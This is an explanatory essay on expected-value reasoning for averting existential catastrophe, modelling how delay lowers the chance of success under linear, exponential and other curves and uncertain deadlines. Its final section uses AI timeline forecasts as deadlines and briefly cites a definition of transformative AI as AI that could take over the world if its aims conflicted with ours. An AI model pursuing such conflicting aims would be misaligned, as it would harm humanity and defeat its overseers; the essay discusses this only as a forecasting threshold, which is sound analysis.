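# Expected value, delay and tiny probabilities in arguments for averting a future catastrophe

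## The argument for acting early, and the terms it uses

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its future potential. One argument for working to avert such a catastrophe, and for starting soon, is based on the expected number of lives lost by waiting. Work that starts now has some chance of averting the catastrophe, but that chance shrinks with delay, and after a certain date the work can no longer help. The expected loss from waiting a day is the chance lost in that day multiplied by the number of lives at stake. Because that number is enormous, the expected loss can be large even if the chance of success was small to begin with.

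The same argument in steps:

1. An existential catastrophe would cost N beings. N, the stakes, is the number of beings who live, or escape a ruined life, only if the catastrophe does not happen.
2. An effort that begins now would raise the probability of averting the catastrophe by some amount, p0.
3. That amount falls with delay. For an effort that begins at time t it is p(t), the success probability, and it reaches zero at a deadline, T.
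4. People should rank their options by the expected number of beings each option saves.
5. So each day of delay has a calculable cost in lives.

Step 5 follows from the premises by multiplication, once we specify how fast p(t) falls. In the simplest version it falls in a straight line, so each day of delay adds the same expected loss. Because this loss is an expected value, a day's delay may not cause any deaths. If the chance of success is small, the day most likely makes no difference, because either the effort would have failed whenever it began or the catastrophe was never coming. Step 5 also leaves out the gains that waiting can bring, such as better information.

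The reasoning is older than the phrase "existential risk". In the seventeenth century, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that a person who cannot find out whether God exists should bet that he does, because the bet risks only a finite stake for the chance of an infinitely happy life. Such reasoning was applied to the future of humanity much later. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. He believed most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war. According to the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* page, the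 term came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined it and sorted the dangers into types. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued that utilitarians should care far more about whether humanity ever settles the stars than about how soon, and that reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of millions of years. In a 2013 article, Bostrom extended the claim beyond utilitarianism, writing that even fairly small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value on many theories of value.

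### Ranking options by expected value

The expected value of an option is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's value times its probability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* adds the rule that the rational option is the one with the highest expected value.

Suppose a rescue service can answer only one of two calls. It is certain to save 10 people if it goes to a nearby reef. Farther out, a ship with 1,000 people aboard is sinking, and the service has a 1-in-50 chance of saving all of them and otherwise saves none. Going to the reef has an expected value of 1 × 10 = 10 lives. Going to the ship has an expected value of (1/50 × 1,000) + (49/50 × 0) = 20 lives. A service that ranks its choices by expected value would go to the ship, although in 49 cases out of 50 it would save nobody and the 10 people on the reef would die as well. If the chance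 of saving the people on the ship were 1 in 100, the two choices would have the same expected value.

A common defence of the rule is that it saves more people on average. Over fifty such nights, a service that always chose the reef would save 500 people, while one that always chose the ship would save 1,000 on average. Even over fifty nights, though, there is about a 36% chance that every attempt at the ship fails. Humanity can go extinct only once, so there is no long series of extinctions averted and suffered over which the results could average out. Anyone who wants to apply premise 4 to a single catastrophe needs another justification for it, or has to treat the effort as one bet among many different ones.

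Pascal's wager is the limiting case of choosing by expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* reconstructs it from three premises: betting on God brings infinite value if God exists, while every other outcome has finite value; a rational person gives God's existence a probability above zero; and rationality requires choosing the act with the highest expected value. Any positive probability times infinity is infinity, so betting on God has the highest expected value whether the probability that God exists is a half or one in a trillion.

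The catastrophe argument differs from Pascal's wager because N is finite. Halving the probability of success halves the expected number of beings saved, so the size of the probability still matters. A finite N also avoids a well-known defect of the wager. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Antony Duff and Alan Hájek pointed out that tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on God also has infinite expected value, as does going out for a hamburger if there is some chance of ending up a believer anyway. Nearly every act has the same highest expected value when the prize is infinite, but with a finite prize the coin toss is worth about half as much as betting on God outright.

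Diderot's objection is harder to answer. He remarked that an imam could reason in just the same way as Pascal. The same objection applies to catastrophes, because anyone can attach a very large number to a different story, including one in which the proposed effort does harm. Defenders of the finite version can answer it only with evidence that one story is more probable than its competitors, and a large N is not evidence of that.

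### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Bostrom's 2002 definition covers risks that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth and risks that could leave it alive but severely and permanently reduce its potential. The second kind matters because, as Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, extinction is a poor test on its own. Humanity will die out eventually, at the latest with the heat death of the universe, so the worry can only be about dying out early. It also need not be a disaster if another species with the same intelligence and capacity for well-being replaced humans. And some events would be about as bad as extinction while leaving people alive. A war or a pandemic might reduce the survivors to subsistence and leave them unable ever to rebuild, or a dictatorship might take permanent control of the world and keep nearly everyone in misery.

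Greaves leans towards defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She prefers expected value to mere possibility because of cases such as a dictatorship with a 99% chance of lasting until humans die out and a 1% chance of falling. A good future is still possible under such a regime, so a definition based only on what remains possible would not count it as an existential catastrophe.

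This breadth makes premise 1 slightly awkward, because people under a permanent tyranny still exist and so are not lost in the way they would be through extinction. N therefore has to include beings who escape a ruined life as well as beings who get to live at all. Counting them together treats a life of misery and a life that never happens as equal losses. The arithmetic needs some simplification of this kind, but a more careful account would weigh the two separately.

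The probabilities in the argument are estimates based on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some people feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time, because people have to act on their best current estimate and the estimate then was not zero. The success probability p(t) is the same kind of estimate, so two well-informed people can disagree about it. If one of them puts it ten times higher at every date, that person's figure for the cost of delay will also be ten times higher.

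### Percentage points and relative reductions

Percentage points measure the absolute change in a probability. A fall in risk from 20% to 19% is one percentage point, and so is a fall from 2% to 1%. In relative terms, the first fall removes a twentieth of the risk and the second removes half. *High risk, low reward*, a paper that disputes the astronomical value often claimed for reducing existential risk, uses these figures to show how much the choice of measure matters.

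The argument for acting early needs the absolute reduction in risk, since the expected number of beings saved is p(t) times N. The claim that a programme "cuts existential risk by 10%" is too ambiguous to give a value for premise 2. If the risk was 20%, the claim could mean that the programme lowered it to 18% or to 10%, and the second reduction saves five times as many beings in expectation.

Equal percentage-point cuts in risk are worth the same only if N is the same, and N may depend on the level of risk. *High risk, low reward* emphasizes this point. If later centuries are as dangerous as the present one, humanity will probably face another catastrophe not long after surviving this one, so there are fewer future beings to save.

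### Whose lives belong in the count

The largest differences in N come from a dispute about people who do not yet exist. On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, including that of people who would otherwise never exist, so the loss from extinction includes all the generations that would have followed. On a person-affecting view, only the good of people who exist or will exist anyway counts, and creating new happy people adds nothing. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, gives the example of choosing whether to have a third child. She holds that, other things equal, the world without that child is exactly as good as the world with it.

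Hardly anyone in the distant future counts as a person who will exist "anyway", because almost any policy that shapes the future also changes which people meet and when they conceive, and so who comes into existence. Bostrom observed in 2003 that the person-affecting view therefore applies in practice to people who are already alive. He estimated that sudden extinction would cut an average of 40 years from each of about six billion lives. He considered this loss to be in the same broad range as poverty or disease, and so a very important concern but not one that dominates all others. He added that if people now alive have even a 1% chance of living long enough to enjoy the resources of a spacefaring civilisation, their own expected loss could be astronomical too. They would then have reason to want that civilisation soon as well as safely.

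Some people who agree with Parfit about the two wars do not count lives. He described a group who see little value in the mere sum of happiness and care instead about science, art and progress towards a just world. They expect the highest achievements in these areas to come in future centuries, which gives them a strong reason to prevent extinction. But that reason provides no value for N, so it cannot be used to calculate the loss from each day of delay. Others reject premise 1. Greaves mentions people who give the relief of suffering strong priority over happiness, and people who think humans do other species more harm than human lives make up for. People with these views may doubt that early extinction would be bad.

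### Two questions in one argument

The argument combines two largely separate questions. The first is how the chance of success changes with time, which bears on premises 2 and 3. This is a question of fact, though the answer is often unknown. The second is whether a small chance of a vast good should outweigh a certain but smaller good, which bears on premise 4. No discovery about the catastrophe would settle this second question, and premise 1 makes it pressing because N makes the good vast.

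Each question can arise without the other. If a surgeon's patient has a 60% chance of recovery with an operation today and 50% with one tomorrow, waiting lowers the patient's chances, but neither probability is tiny. The rescue service has only a small chance of success, but it gains nothing by calculating how much each day of delay would lose. People can also accept only half of the argument. Someone who thinks the odds are worsening fast may still refuse to give up a sure rescue for a one-in-a-billion hope. Someone else may rank everything by expected value but believe that the odds will stay the same for the next ten years, in which case a day's delay now loses nothing. On the question about small chances, the view philosophers call fanaticism is that for any sure good and any probability, however small, some large enough payoff at that probability is better.

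One imagined case can test both questions. An effort that begins today has a 1% chance of success, meaning that it raises the probability of averting an existential catastrophe by one percentage point. The deadline is 20 years away. The catastrophe threatens 8 billion beings, roughly the number of people now alive, or 10^16 if future generations count. The larger figure comes from Bostrom's 2013 article, where he calls it conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Thorstad quotes this passage in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a series he wrote to show that estimates of this kind are inflated. The 1% and the 20 years are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not forecasts for any actual danger.

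## From a linearly falling chance to a number of beings per day

In the simplest version of the argument, the success probability falls in a straight line from p0 today to zero at the deadline, T. For an effort that begins at time t, no later than the deadline, it is

p(t) = p0 × (1 − t/T)

Multiplying p(t) by the stakes, N, gives the expected number of beings saved. Starting now saves N × p0 beings in expectation, so waiting until time t costs

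N × p0 − N × p(t) = p0 × N × t/T

Dividing by t gives the expected loss per unit of time, p0 × N/T. This rate does not depend on t, so the expected loss is the same for every day before the deadline. Doubling p0 or N doubles the daily loss, and doubling T halves it.

In the running example, p0 is 1%, T is 20 years and N is 8 billion. An effort that starts today saves 1% of 8 billion beings in expectation, which is 80 million. An effort that starts in a year has a 0.95% chance of success, so it saves 76 million in expectation. The year's delay reduces the expected number saved by 4 million, or about 11,000 for each day. If future generations count and N is 10^16, a year's delay reduces it by 5 × 10^12, or about 14 billion for each day. That daily figure is larger than the world's present population, although the effort's chance of success is the same.

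One day's delay lowers the success probability by about 1.4 in a million, so the figure of 11,000 represents a roughly 1-in-730,000 chance of losing all 8 billion lives. Decision analysts measure risks of this size in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of immediate, painless death. Horvitz and Rutledge (2013), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, used micromorts to measure the harm of delaying a patient's treatment. In the running example, a day's delay exposes each person alive to about 1.4 micromorts, if we ignore the condition that the death be painless.

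Horvitz and Rutledge also used a formula of the same form as the linear model. Their program, Protos, calculated how long a computer should keep analysing a medical emergency before recommending a treatment. In one of their formulas, the value of treatment falls by a fixed amount every second until it reaches zero. In another, it falls exponentially. An emergency physician who had seen what delay does to patients estimated the rates of decline. Nobody has comparable experience of existential catastrophes. The linear model shows how the inputs combine, but no data support its assumption that the chance falls in a straight line.

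### The same loss each day, but a growing share of what is left

In the linear model, each year of delay removes 0.05 percentage points from the success probability, which is a growing proportion of the chance that remains. The first year removes 5% of it. After ten years of delay the chance is down to 0.5%, so another year removes 10% of it. After 15 years another year removes 20%, and the last year before the deadline removes everything that is left. In general, the proportion lost per unit of time is 1/(T − t).

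Each year of delay loses 4 million beings in expectation, whether the delay begins today or in year 15. That loss is four times as large in year 15 as a proportion of what the effort can still achieve, because starting then saves 20 million beings in expectation, while starting today saves 80 million. If the same people could instead work on a project that saves 30 million whenever they begin it, they should choose the effort against the catastrophe today and the other project in year 15. So a late start can be a poor use of resources even though each further day of delay still loses the same number of beings in expectation.

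### The success probability is a difference

p(t), the difference the effort makes, is easily confused with the probability that humanity survives. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving without the effort and a 91% chance if the effort starts now. Then p0 is one percentage point. Using 91% instead would give a loss of 364 million beings a year rather than 4 million, because every future in which humanity survives anyway would be counted as a result of the effort. The linear decline to zero would also be wrong, because humanity still has a 90% chance of survival if the effort starts after the deadline.

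People can make the same mistake less obviously by using the chance that a project finds a solution as p0. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) values extra work on a risk by multiplying the probability that humanity will face the problem by the probability that a marginal unit of work will solve it. What other people would do also matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, a project has a 25% chance of finding a way to stop it, and other people independently have a 60% chance of finding one in time. The project makes the difference only if the danger is real, the project succeeds and everyone else fails, which has a probability of 0.10 × 0.25 × 0.40, or 1%, as in the running example. The project's leaders could truthfully say that they have a 25% chance of success, but using that number for p0 would make the estimated loss from delay 25 times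 too high.

The loss of 11,000 beings also assumes that the whole effort starts a day late. If 1,000 people make up the effort and only one starts a day late, the other 999 still start on time, so the loss from that person's delay is smaller. Dividing the 11,000 evenly would give a loss of 11 beings per person.

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, a forum post, makes an even split of this kind. Its middle estimate assumes that 2,500 researchers have a 50% chance of cutting extinction risk by 5% over five years. Dividing the benefit equally among the researchers and the years gives about a million years of life saved per researcher per year. More pessimistic inputs give about 40 years of life. The post multiplies all the years of life at stake by the 5%, which is correct only if the 5% means five percentage points. If it is a relative reduction, the result should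 be smaller.

A commenter on a similar post, *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, objected that dividing the total evenly among researchers gives the average contribution, but a person deciding whether to join needs to know the marginal contribution. The commenter expected 500 researchers to have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would have. If so, the last person to join adds less than the average, and each day that one of the 1,000 delays joining loses fewer than 11 beings.

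### What could justify a straight line

For short delays, a straight line is a good approximation to almost any smooth curve. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a paper on computer programs that have to act under time pressure, defends a fixed loss per unit of time on these grounds, with keeping a taxi waiting as one example. Such losses cannot add up forever, because the total value at stake is finite, but the approximation is useful when the delay is short and the loss is small.

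This defence supports a constant loss per day over the next few weeks, but not the figure of 11,000. The daily loss depends on how steeply the true curve is falling now, and p0/T is only the average slope between now and the deadline. If the success probability halves every ten years, the loss from the first day of delay is about 15,000 beings. If the probability instead follows p0 × (1 − (t/T)²), which is nearly flat at the start, the first day's loss is between one and two beings. Anyone using the linear model as a short-term approximation needs to estimate the current slope separately.

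A better defence of the specific slope is that the chance of success may be proportional to the working time left. For example, a lost hiker is equally likely to be in any of 20 sectors of a forest. A team can search one sector a day, and a storm will end the search in 20 days. Each day of delay leaves one more sector unsearched, so the chance of finding the hiker falls linearly, by exactly a twentieth of its original value per day.

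The linear model, however, assumes that all the sectors are equally likely. If some are likelier than others, a sensible team leaves the least promising until last. A day's delay then means skipping the least promising sector, which reduces the chance of success by less than a twentieth. Many kinds of work have similarly diminishing returns, so the first days of delay reduce the chance by less than the linear model implies, and later days reduce it by more.

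Research problems often have no sectors to count. In an earlier essay on problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt supposes that a problem remains unsolved until people have put in some amount of work, D, and is then completely solved. Nobody knows D in advance, so the chance of success is the probability that people can do that much work before the deadline. If D is equally likely to be anything from zero to 20 years of work, each year of delay rules out an equal share of the possible values, so the chance of success falls linearly.

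Cotton-Barratt argues for a different assumption when people do not know even the order of magnitude of D. He treats each doubling of the work as equally likely to bring success, at least within a plausible range. If x is the least work that might be enough and y is the most that might be necessary, the chance of success with z units of work is

log(z/x) / log(y/x)

Suppose that the work needs at least one year to have any chance of success, and that a full 20 years gives the running example's 1% chance. The first year of delay means an expected loss of about 1.4 million beings, roughly a third of the linear figure. Cutting the working time from 20 years to ten loses 18.5 million, as does cutting it from two years to one. The logarithmic assumption seems more natural than the linear one for a problem that nobody knows how to approach. The linear assumption is more plausible for work whose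 pace and total length people can estimate, like searching a forest.

### How other curves change the cost

The straight line is one of many curves that start at 1% and reach zero by year 20. The table gives the expected loss from delay, in millions of beings, for several of these curves when N is 8 billion.

| How the chance falls | First year of delay | First ten years | Twentieth year |
|---|---|---|---|
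| Straight line: 1 − t/T | 4.0 | 40 | 4.0 |
| Exponential: halves every ten years | 5.4 | 40 | 21.4 |
| Steep, then flat: (1 − t/T)² | 7.8 | 60 | 0.2 |
| Flat, then steep: 1 − (t/T)² | 0.2 | 20 | 7.8 |
| Logarithmic in the working time left | 1.4 | 18.5 | 0 |
| A job that needs five years | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over the full 20 years, the expected loss is 80 million beings on every curve, because each starts at the same chance and ends at zero. The linear model's 4 million a year is therefore always correct as an average over the whole period. But someone deciding whether to start this year or next needs the expected loss for this particular year, which ranges from zero to 7.8 million.

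An exponential decline makes sense if the opportunity has the same chance of closing every year. With a ten-year half-life, each year of delay removes about 6.7% of whatever chance remains. The curve never reaches zero on its own. A quarter of the original chance remains at year 20, and the deadline removes it all at once, which is why so much is lost in the twentieth year.

The two squared curves can arise from efforts with more than one part. Suppose that each of two independent steps is still possible at time t with probability 1 − t/T. If the effort needs both steps, the chance falls as (1 − t/T)², so early delay reduces it sharply. A treaty that needs the consent of two governments might follow this steep curve. If either step is enough, the chance falls as 1 − (t/T)², because the effort fails only once both steps have become impossible. Vaccine development might follow this flat curve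 if either of two laboratories could produce the vaccine.

If a job takes exactly five years, the team can start at any time up to year 15 and still finish, so a year's delay now loses nothing. If it starts any later, it loses the whole 1% chance, or an expected 80 million beings. The team still has reason to start before year 15, because estimates of how long a job takes are often wrong and the deadline may be uncertain too. But the average loss from delay can be high even when a year's delay now would make no difference.

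Some declines measured in medicine are close to linear. *LDIAED*, a paper on software for automated defibrillators, gives survival rates after cardiac arrest by time to shock. About 90% of patients survive if the shock comes within the first minute, 50% at five minutes and 30% at seven, a loss of ten percentage points a minute. The decline then slows, with about 10% surviving at nine to 11 minutes and 2% to 5% beyond 12. Buter, Nazarian and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic placement of volunteer responder system defibrillators*, cite a loss of "roughly 10%" for each minute of delay. This fits the figures in *LDIAED* only if it means ten percentage points, because a relative fall of 10% a minute from the same starting point would leave about 48% alive at seven minutes.

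The chance of surviving burial in an avalanche falls slowly at first and then faster, rather than linearly. In *Avalanche Survival Rates in Switzerland, 1981-2020*, Rauch, Brugger and colleagues (2024) studied 1,643 people buried with their heads and chests under the snow, and estimated a 91% chance of survival after ten minutes, 76% after 15 and 31% after 30. The chance fell by about one percentage point a minute for the first ten minutes, and then by about three a minute as victims began to suffocate. A linear fall from 100% at the start to 31% at 30 minutes would have meant a drop of 23 points in the first ten minutes, instead of the estimated nine. The estimates are uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 51% at 30 minutes, but the slow early decline also appears in the data for the 1980s alone.

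In both cases the shape reflects what is happening in the patient's body, and researchers could estimate it from many cases. For an existential catastrophe, the best available substitute is an explanation of why delay reduces the chance of success. Delay might use up working time, close off necessary steps or let an opportunity expire. Without such an explanation, there is little reason to prefer 4 million for the first year's delay to 0.2 million or 7.8 million.

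### The expected cost of delayed action

There is a more general measure that does not depend on any particular curve. Horvitz and Seiver (2013), in *Time-Critical Action*, define the expected cost of delayed action as the expected value of the best action now minus the expected value of the best action at a later time t. They write it as

ECDA = max_A Σ_j u(A, H_j, now) p(H_j|E) − max_A Σ_j u(A, H_j, t) p(H_j|E)

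Each H_j is a situation the decision-maker might be in, such as one of the injuries a patient might have, and p(H_j|E) is its probability given the evidence E. The term u(A, H_j, t) is the value of taking action A at time t in that situation. The best action at a given time is the available action with the highest expected value.

The linear model is the special case in which value means the number of beings saved and the only choice is between starting the effort and doing nothing. Doing nothing saves no additional beings, so its value is zero. Starting the effort at time t has an expected value of N × p(t). The expected cost of delayed action is therefore N × p0 − N × p(t), which equals p0 × N × t/T when p(t) falls in a straight line. For a year's delay in the running example, it is 80 million minus 76 million, or 4 million beings.

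The general measure also covers cases in which people have an alternative. Suppose they could instead build shelters that would save 30 million beings in expectation, whenever the work began. After 12.5 years of delay, the original effort would also save 30 million in expectation, and from then on the shelters would be the better choice. The loss from delay would therefore stop growing at 50 million, whereas in the linear model it rises to 80 million.

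The formula uses the same evidence E in both terms, so it leaves out anything people might learn while they wait. It also assumes that they will choose the best action when they act. Horvitz and Seiver offer a second formula for cases where they might not, which replaces the value of the best later action with the average value of the actions people might take. If a year's delay brought a 10% chance of picking a useless effort, the value of starting then would fall from 76 million to 68.4 million, and the loss from the delay would rise from 4 million to 11.6 million. Horvitz and Seiver describe their original measure as an upper bound on the loss from delay. But their second formula implies that it is a lower bound, at least when people who act now would act correctly, because later mistakes can only add to the loss.

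The measure came from Vista, a project that began in 1991 to help engineers at NASA's Mission Control Center in Houston monitor the Space Shuttle's engines. The engineers had more data on their screens than they could take in during a crisis, so the software ranked possible faults by the expected cost of delay in reviewing them. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013) describes how the project obtained some of its numbers. For one fault, a propellant failure while an engine was firing, an expert estimated how the probability of damaging or destroying the engine would change as it kept firing.

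Horvitz and Seiver then applied the measure to accident victims, to help paramedics decide whom to take to hospital first. In one of their cases, an unconscious motorcyclist most probably had a severe and permanent brain injury. Prompt treatment typically makes no difference to such injuries, so this diagnosis gave no reason to hurry. The reason to move him at once was a 10% chance of bleeding inside the skull, for which prompt treatment could make a large difference. Urgency depended on how much each hour of delay would change the outcome, not on how bad the patient's prospects were overall.

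The trauma surgeons who advised them did not expect survival to fall in a straight line. The time since the accident therefore mattered, because an extra ten minutes could reduce a patient's chance of survival much more at one stage than at another. The linear model avoids this problem because each day of delay before the deadline reduces the chance by the same amount. On any of the other curves, the reduction depends on how far along the curve the delay occurs.

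## How the result depends on the assumed deadline

In the linear formula, each unit of delay reduces the expected number of beings saved by p0 × N/T, so if p0 is fixed, a nearer deadline makes each day's delay more harmful. In the running example, with p0 held at 1%, moving the deadline from 20 years away to five raises the expected loss from a year's delay from 4 million beings to 16 million. Holding p0 fixed assumes that an effort with five years to work has the same chance of success as one with 20.

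For a lot of work, more time means a better chance. Suppose that the chance is proportional to the time available:

p(t) = k(T − t)

Here k is the chance gained per unit of working time, and p0 equals k × T. Each unit of delay then reduces the expected value by k × N, which does not depend on T. k has to be 0.05 percentage points a year to match the running example at 20 years. The table compares the two assumptions, with beings in millions.

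| Deadline | p0 fixed: saved by starting now | p0 fixed: lost per year of delay | Proportional: p0 | Proportional: saved by starting now | Proportional: lost per year of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 80 | 16 | 0.25% | 20 | 4 |
| 20 years | 80 | 4 | 1% | 80 | 4 |
| 50 years | 80 | 1.6 | 2.5% | 200 | 4 |

If the chance of success is proportional to the time available, learning that the deadline is five years away instead of 20 lowers the expected number of beings saved from 80 million to 20 million. Each day's delay still reduces that number by about 11,000. A closer deadline therefore makes each day matter more only if the chance of success stays roughly the same despite the shorter time.

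With a five-year deadline, a year's delay removes a fifth of what the effort could have achieved under either assumption. But whether the effort is still worth choosing depends on which assumption is used. With p0 fixed, it still beats an alternative that would save 30 million beings no matter when that alternative began. With a proportional chance, the effort is worth only 20 million, so the news about the deadline is a reason to switch to the alternative.

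The right assumption depends on how the effort would respond to having less time. A fixed p0 suits a programme that people can compress, for example by hiring more staff, so that they do a larger share of the work in each remaining year. The proportional version suits work that goes at a set pace. In the search for the lost hiker, if a storm were due on day five instead of day 20, the searchers would have time for only five sectors, but a wasted day would still mean just one fewer sector searched. Many efforts probably fall in between. A person who estimated a 1% chance for a 20-year deadline has to estimate it again when the deadline changes.

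### When nobody knows the deadline

Usually people have a range of possible deadlines, each with some probability. If p0 is the same for all of them, the expected loss per unit of time, at the first moment of delay, is

p0 × N × E[1/T]

where E[1/T] is the average of 1/T, weighted by probability. It is tempting to work out the average deadline, E[T], and use that in the linear formula instead. The answer will be too low whenever the deadline is uncertain, because near deadlines raise 1/T by more than distant ones lower it. Moving a deadline from ten years to five raises 1/T from 0.1 to 0.2, while moving it from ten years to 15 lowers it only to 0.067.

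Suppose there is a 10% chance that the deadline is three years away, a 40% chance that it is ten years away and a 50% chance that it is 40 years away. The average deadline is 24.3 years, and 1/24.3 is 0.041 a year. The average of 1/T is

0.10/3 + 0.40/10 + 0.50/40 = 0.086 a year

In the running example, this makes the loss 6.9 million beings a year instead of 3.3 million. The three-year deadline has only a 10% probability but accounts for 39% of the total. The 40-year deadline, the most likely of the three, accounts for 15%. If N is 10^16, all the losses are 1.25 million times larger and the shares are the same.

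The expected loss starts at 6.9 million beings a year, falls to 4.2 million a year after year three, when the nearest deadline has passed, and falls to 1 million a year after year ten. Each possible deadline has its own straight line, but their average is a curve that drops steeply and then flattens. Multiplying the initial rate by 20 years would give a loss of 137 million beings, which is more than the effort could have saved.

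With a proportional chance, none of this happens. Each year of delay loses k × N for every deadline that has not yet passed, so the loss in each of the first three years is 4 million, however the probabilities are spread. The uncertainty affects only the total that the effort can achieve. This is k × N × E[T], or about 97 million here, so the simple average of the deadlines is the right one to use for it.

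### Deadlines that may be almost here

The average of 1/T can be very large, or even infinite, when the deadline might be very close. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 40 years. The average deadline is 20 years, as in the running example, but E[1/T] is infinite. If we rule out deadlines in the first year, the initial loss is 7.6 million beings a year. Ruling out only the first day gives 19 million, and ruling out only the first second gives 42 million. The loss grows without limit as the excluded period shrinks.

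The rate of loss is infinite only at the first instant, and no delay can lose more than the 80 million beings the effort would have saved. In this example, a year's delay loses 9.4 million and a day's delay loses about 58,000. The loss from a day's delay is still more than five times what it would be with a known deadline of 20 years, and about two-thirds of the 58,000 comes from deadlines less than a year away.

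Those are also the cases in which a fixed p0 is hardest to believe. It implies that an effort starting an hour before the deadline has a 1% chance of averting the catastrophe, the same as one starting 40 years before. The remedy is to let p0 depend on T and calculate N × E[p0(T)/T]. The average stays finite if p0 shrinks at least in proportion to T when T is small.

The correction can matter even when no deadline is that close. In the example with deadlines of three, ten and 40 years, suppose that an effort has a 1% chance of success if it has ten years, and a proportionally smaller chance with less time. The chance in the three-year case then starts at 0.3%. If the chance still falls in a straight line to each deadline, the initial loss drops from 6.9 million beings a year to 5 million, and the three-year case accounts for 16% of that loss instead of 39%. When most of the estimated loss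 from delay comes from the nearest deadlines, the estimate therefore depends on what the effort could get done by then.

### A catastrophe that could come on any date

A straight line can also arise when the work takes no time. Suppose a house has faulty wiring that will start a fire on one night in the next 20 years, with every night equally likely. A smoke alarm works from the moment someone installs it. The chance that an alarm installed at time t is in place before the fire is 1 − t/T, where T is 20 years.

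The same reasoning applies to a catastrophe whose date is uniformly distributed between now and T. If an effort that begins before the catastrophe has a chance p0 of averting it, the probability of success as seen from today again follows the linear formula, except that T is now the latest date on which the catastrophe could happen. A year's delay reduces the expected number of beings saved by 4 million, because there is a 5% chance that the catastrophe happens during that year, and if it does, the world has lost a 1% chance of saving 8 billion.

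The two cases differ for people who start late. Suppose someone arrives in year ten and finds that the catastrophe has not happened. That person still has the full 1% chance, so starting then saves 80 million beings in expectation. Judged from the beginning, a start in year ten was worth only 40 million, because there was an even chance that the catastrophe would come first. The value declines only from that earlier point of view. If the work needs the whole 20 years, however, a person who starts in year ten really does have only a 0.5% chance.

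If the catastrophe is sudden, people who start trying to avert it later have more reason to hurry than those who started earlier. In year ten, the catastrophe is equally likely to happen at any time in the next ten years, so the expected loss from another year's delay is 8 million beings. In year 15, with only five years left, the expected loss is 16 million. Trying to avert the catastrophe remains worthwhile until it happens.

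In this kind of case, the loss from delay depends on the probability that the catastrophe happens during the delay, not on E[1/T]. If the catastrophe can come only at exactly three, ten or 40 years, with the probabilities used earlier, an effort that works instantly loses nothing by waiting two years, but waiting past year three loses 8 million all at once. Two people can therefore agree on every date and probability and still disagree about how much a year's delay loses, because one is thinking of work that takes time and the other of an action that works instantly.

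### Which deadlines people assume now

Most dates now used as deadlines are forecasts about artificial intelligence. Some of the earliest come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. They mean, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

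In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median date of 2038 for "transformative" AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if its aims conflicted with ours and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from three to 100 years. He argues that informed people disagree too much for anyone to hold a narrow range of dates, and that giving a single year misleads nearly everyone who hears it. In early 2026, Metaculus, a site that pools many contributors' forecasts, put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

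T in the argument is the date after which an effort can no longer avert a catastrophe, and none of these dates gives it directly. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, separates the arrival of a capability from a "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. T is the point of no return, which could come after a powerful system appears if people still have time to correct mistakes. Alexander thinks there is an even chance that ten years or more will pass between AI that could do most knowledge work and AI that actually does half of it. That delay matters if the danger depends on widespread use. T could also come earlier for an effort such as a treaty or a safety method, which has to be in place before anyone builds the system. Ord's definition is the closest to a deadline, since he chose his threshold as the point by which most plans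 would need to have produced results. A summary of his interview with Rob Wiblin describes that threshold as the deadline for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.

If we treat transformative AI as the deadline anyway, Ord's figures give a minimum for the loss from delay. He gives a 10% chance that it arrives within three years, about 20% within five, 50% within 12 and 90% within 100. Placing the probability in each band at the band's latest date gives the lowest value of E[1/T] that fits these figures, 0.082 a year. With p0 fixed at 1%, the initial loss is then at least 6.6 million beings a year. Using the earliest dates instead gives a minimum average deadline of 16.6 years, so someone who used the average deadline in place of E[1/T] would calculate a loss of at most 4.8 million a year.

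The AI Futures forecast implies a much larger loss from delay. If there is a 35–65% chance that the deadline falls within 14 months, the initial loss is at least 24 million to 45 million beings a year, before we count any later deadline. But this again assumes that 14 months of work would have the full 1% chance of success. If the chance is proportional to time, 14 months gives less than 0.06%, and an effort that begins today saves about 4.7 million beings in expectation if that deadline is the true one. The forecast therefore gives the largest loss from delay under the first assumption but the smallest expected benefit from the whole effort under the second, so anyone who cites it needs to say what people could accomplish in 14 months.

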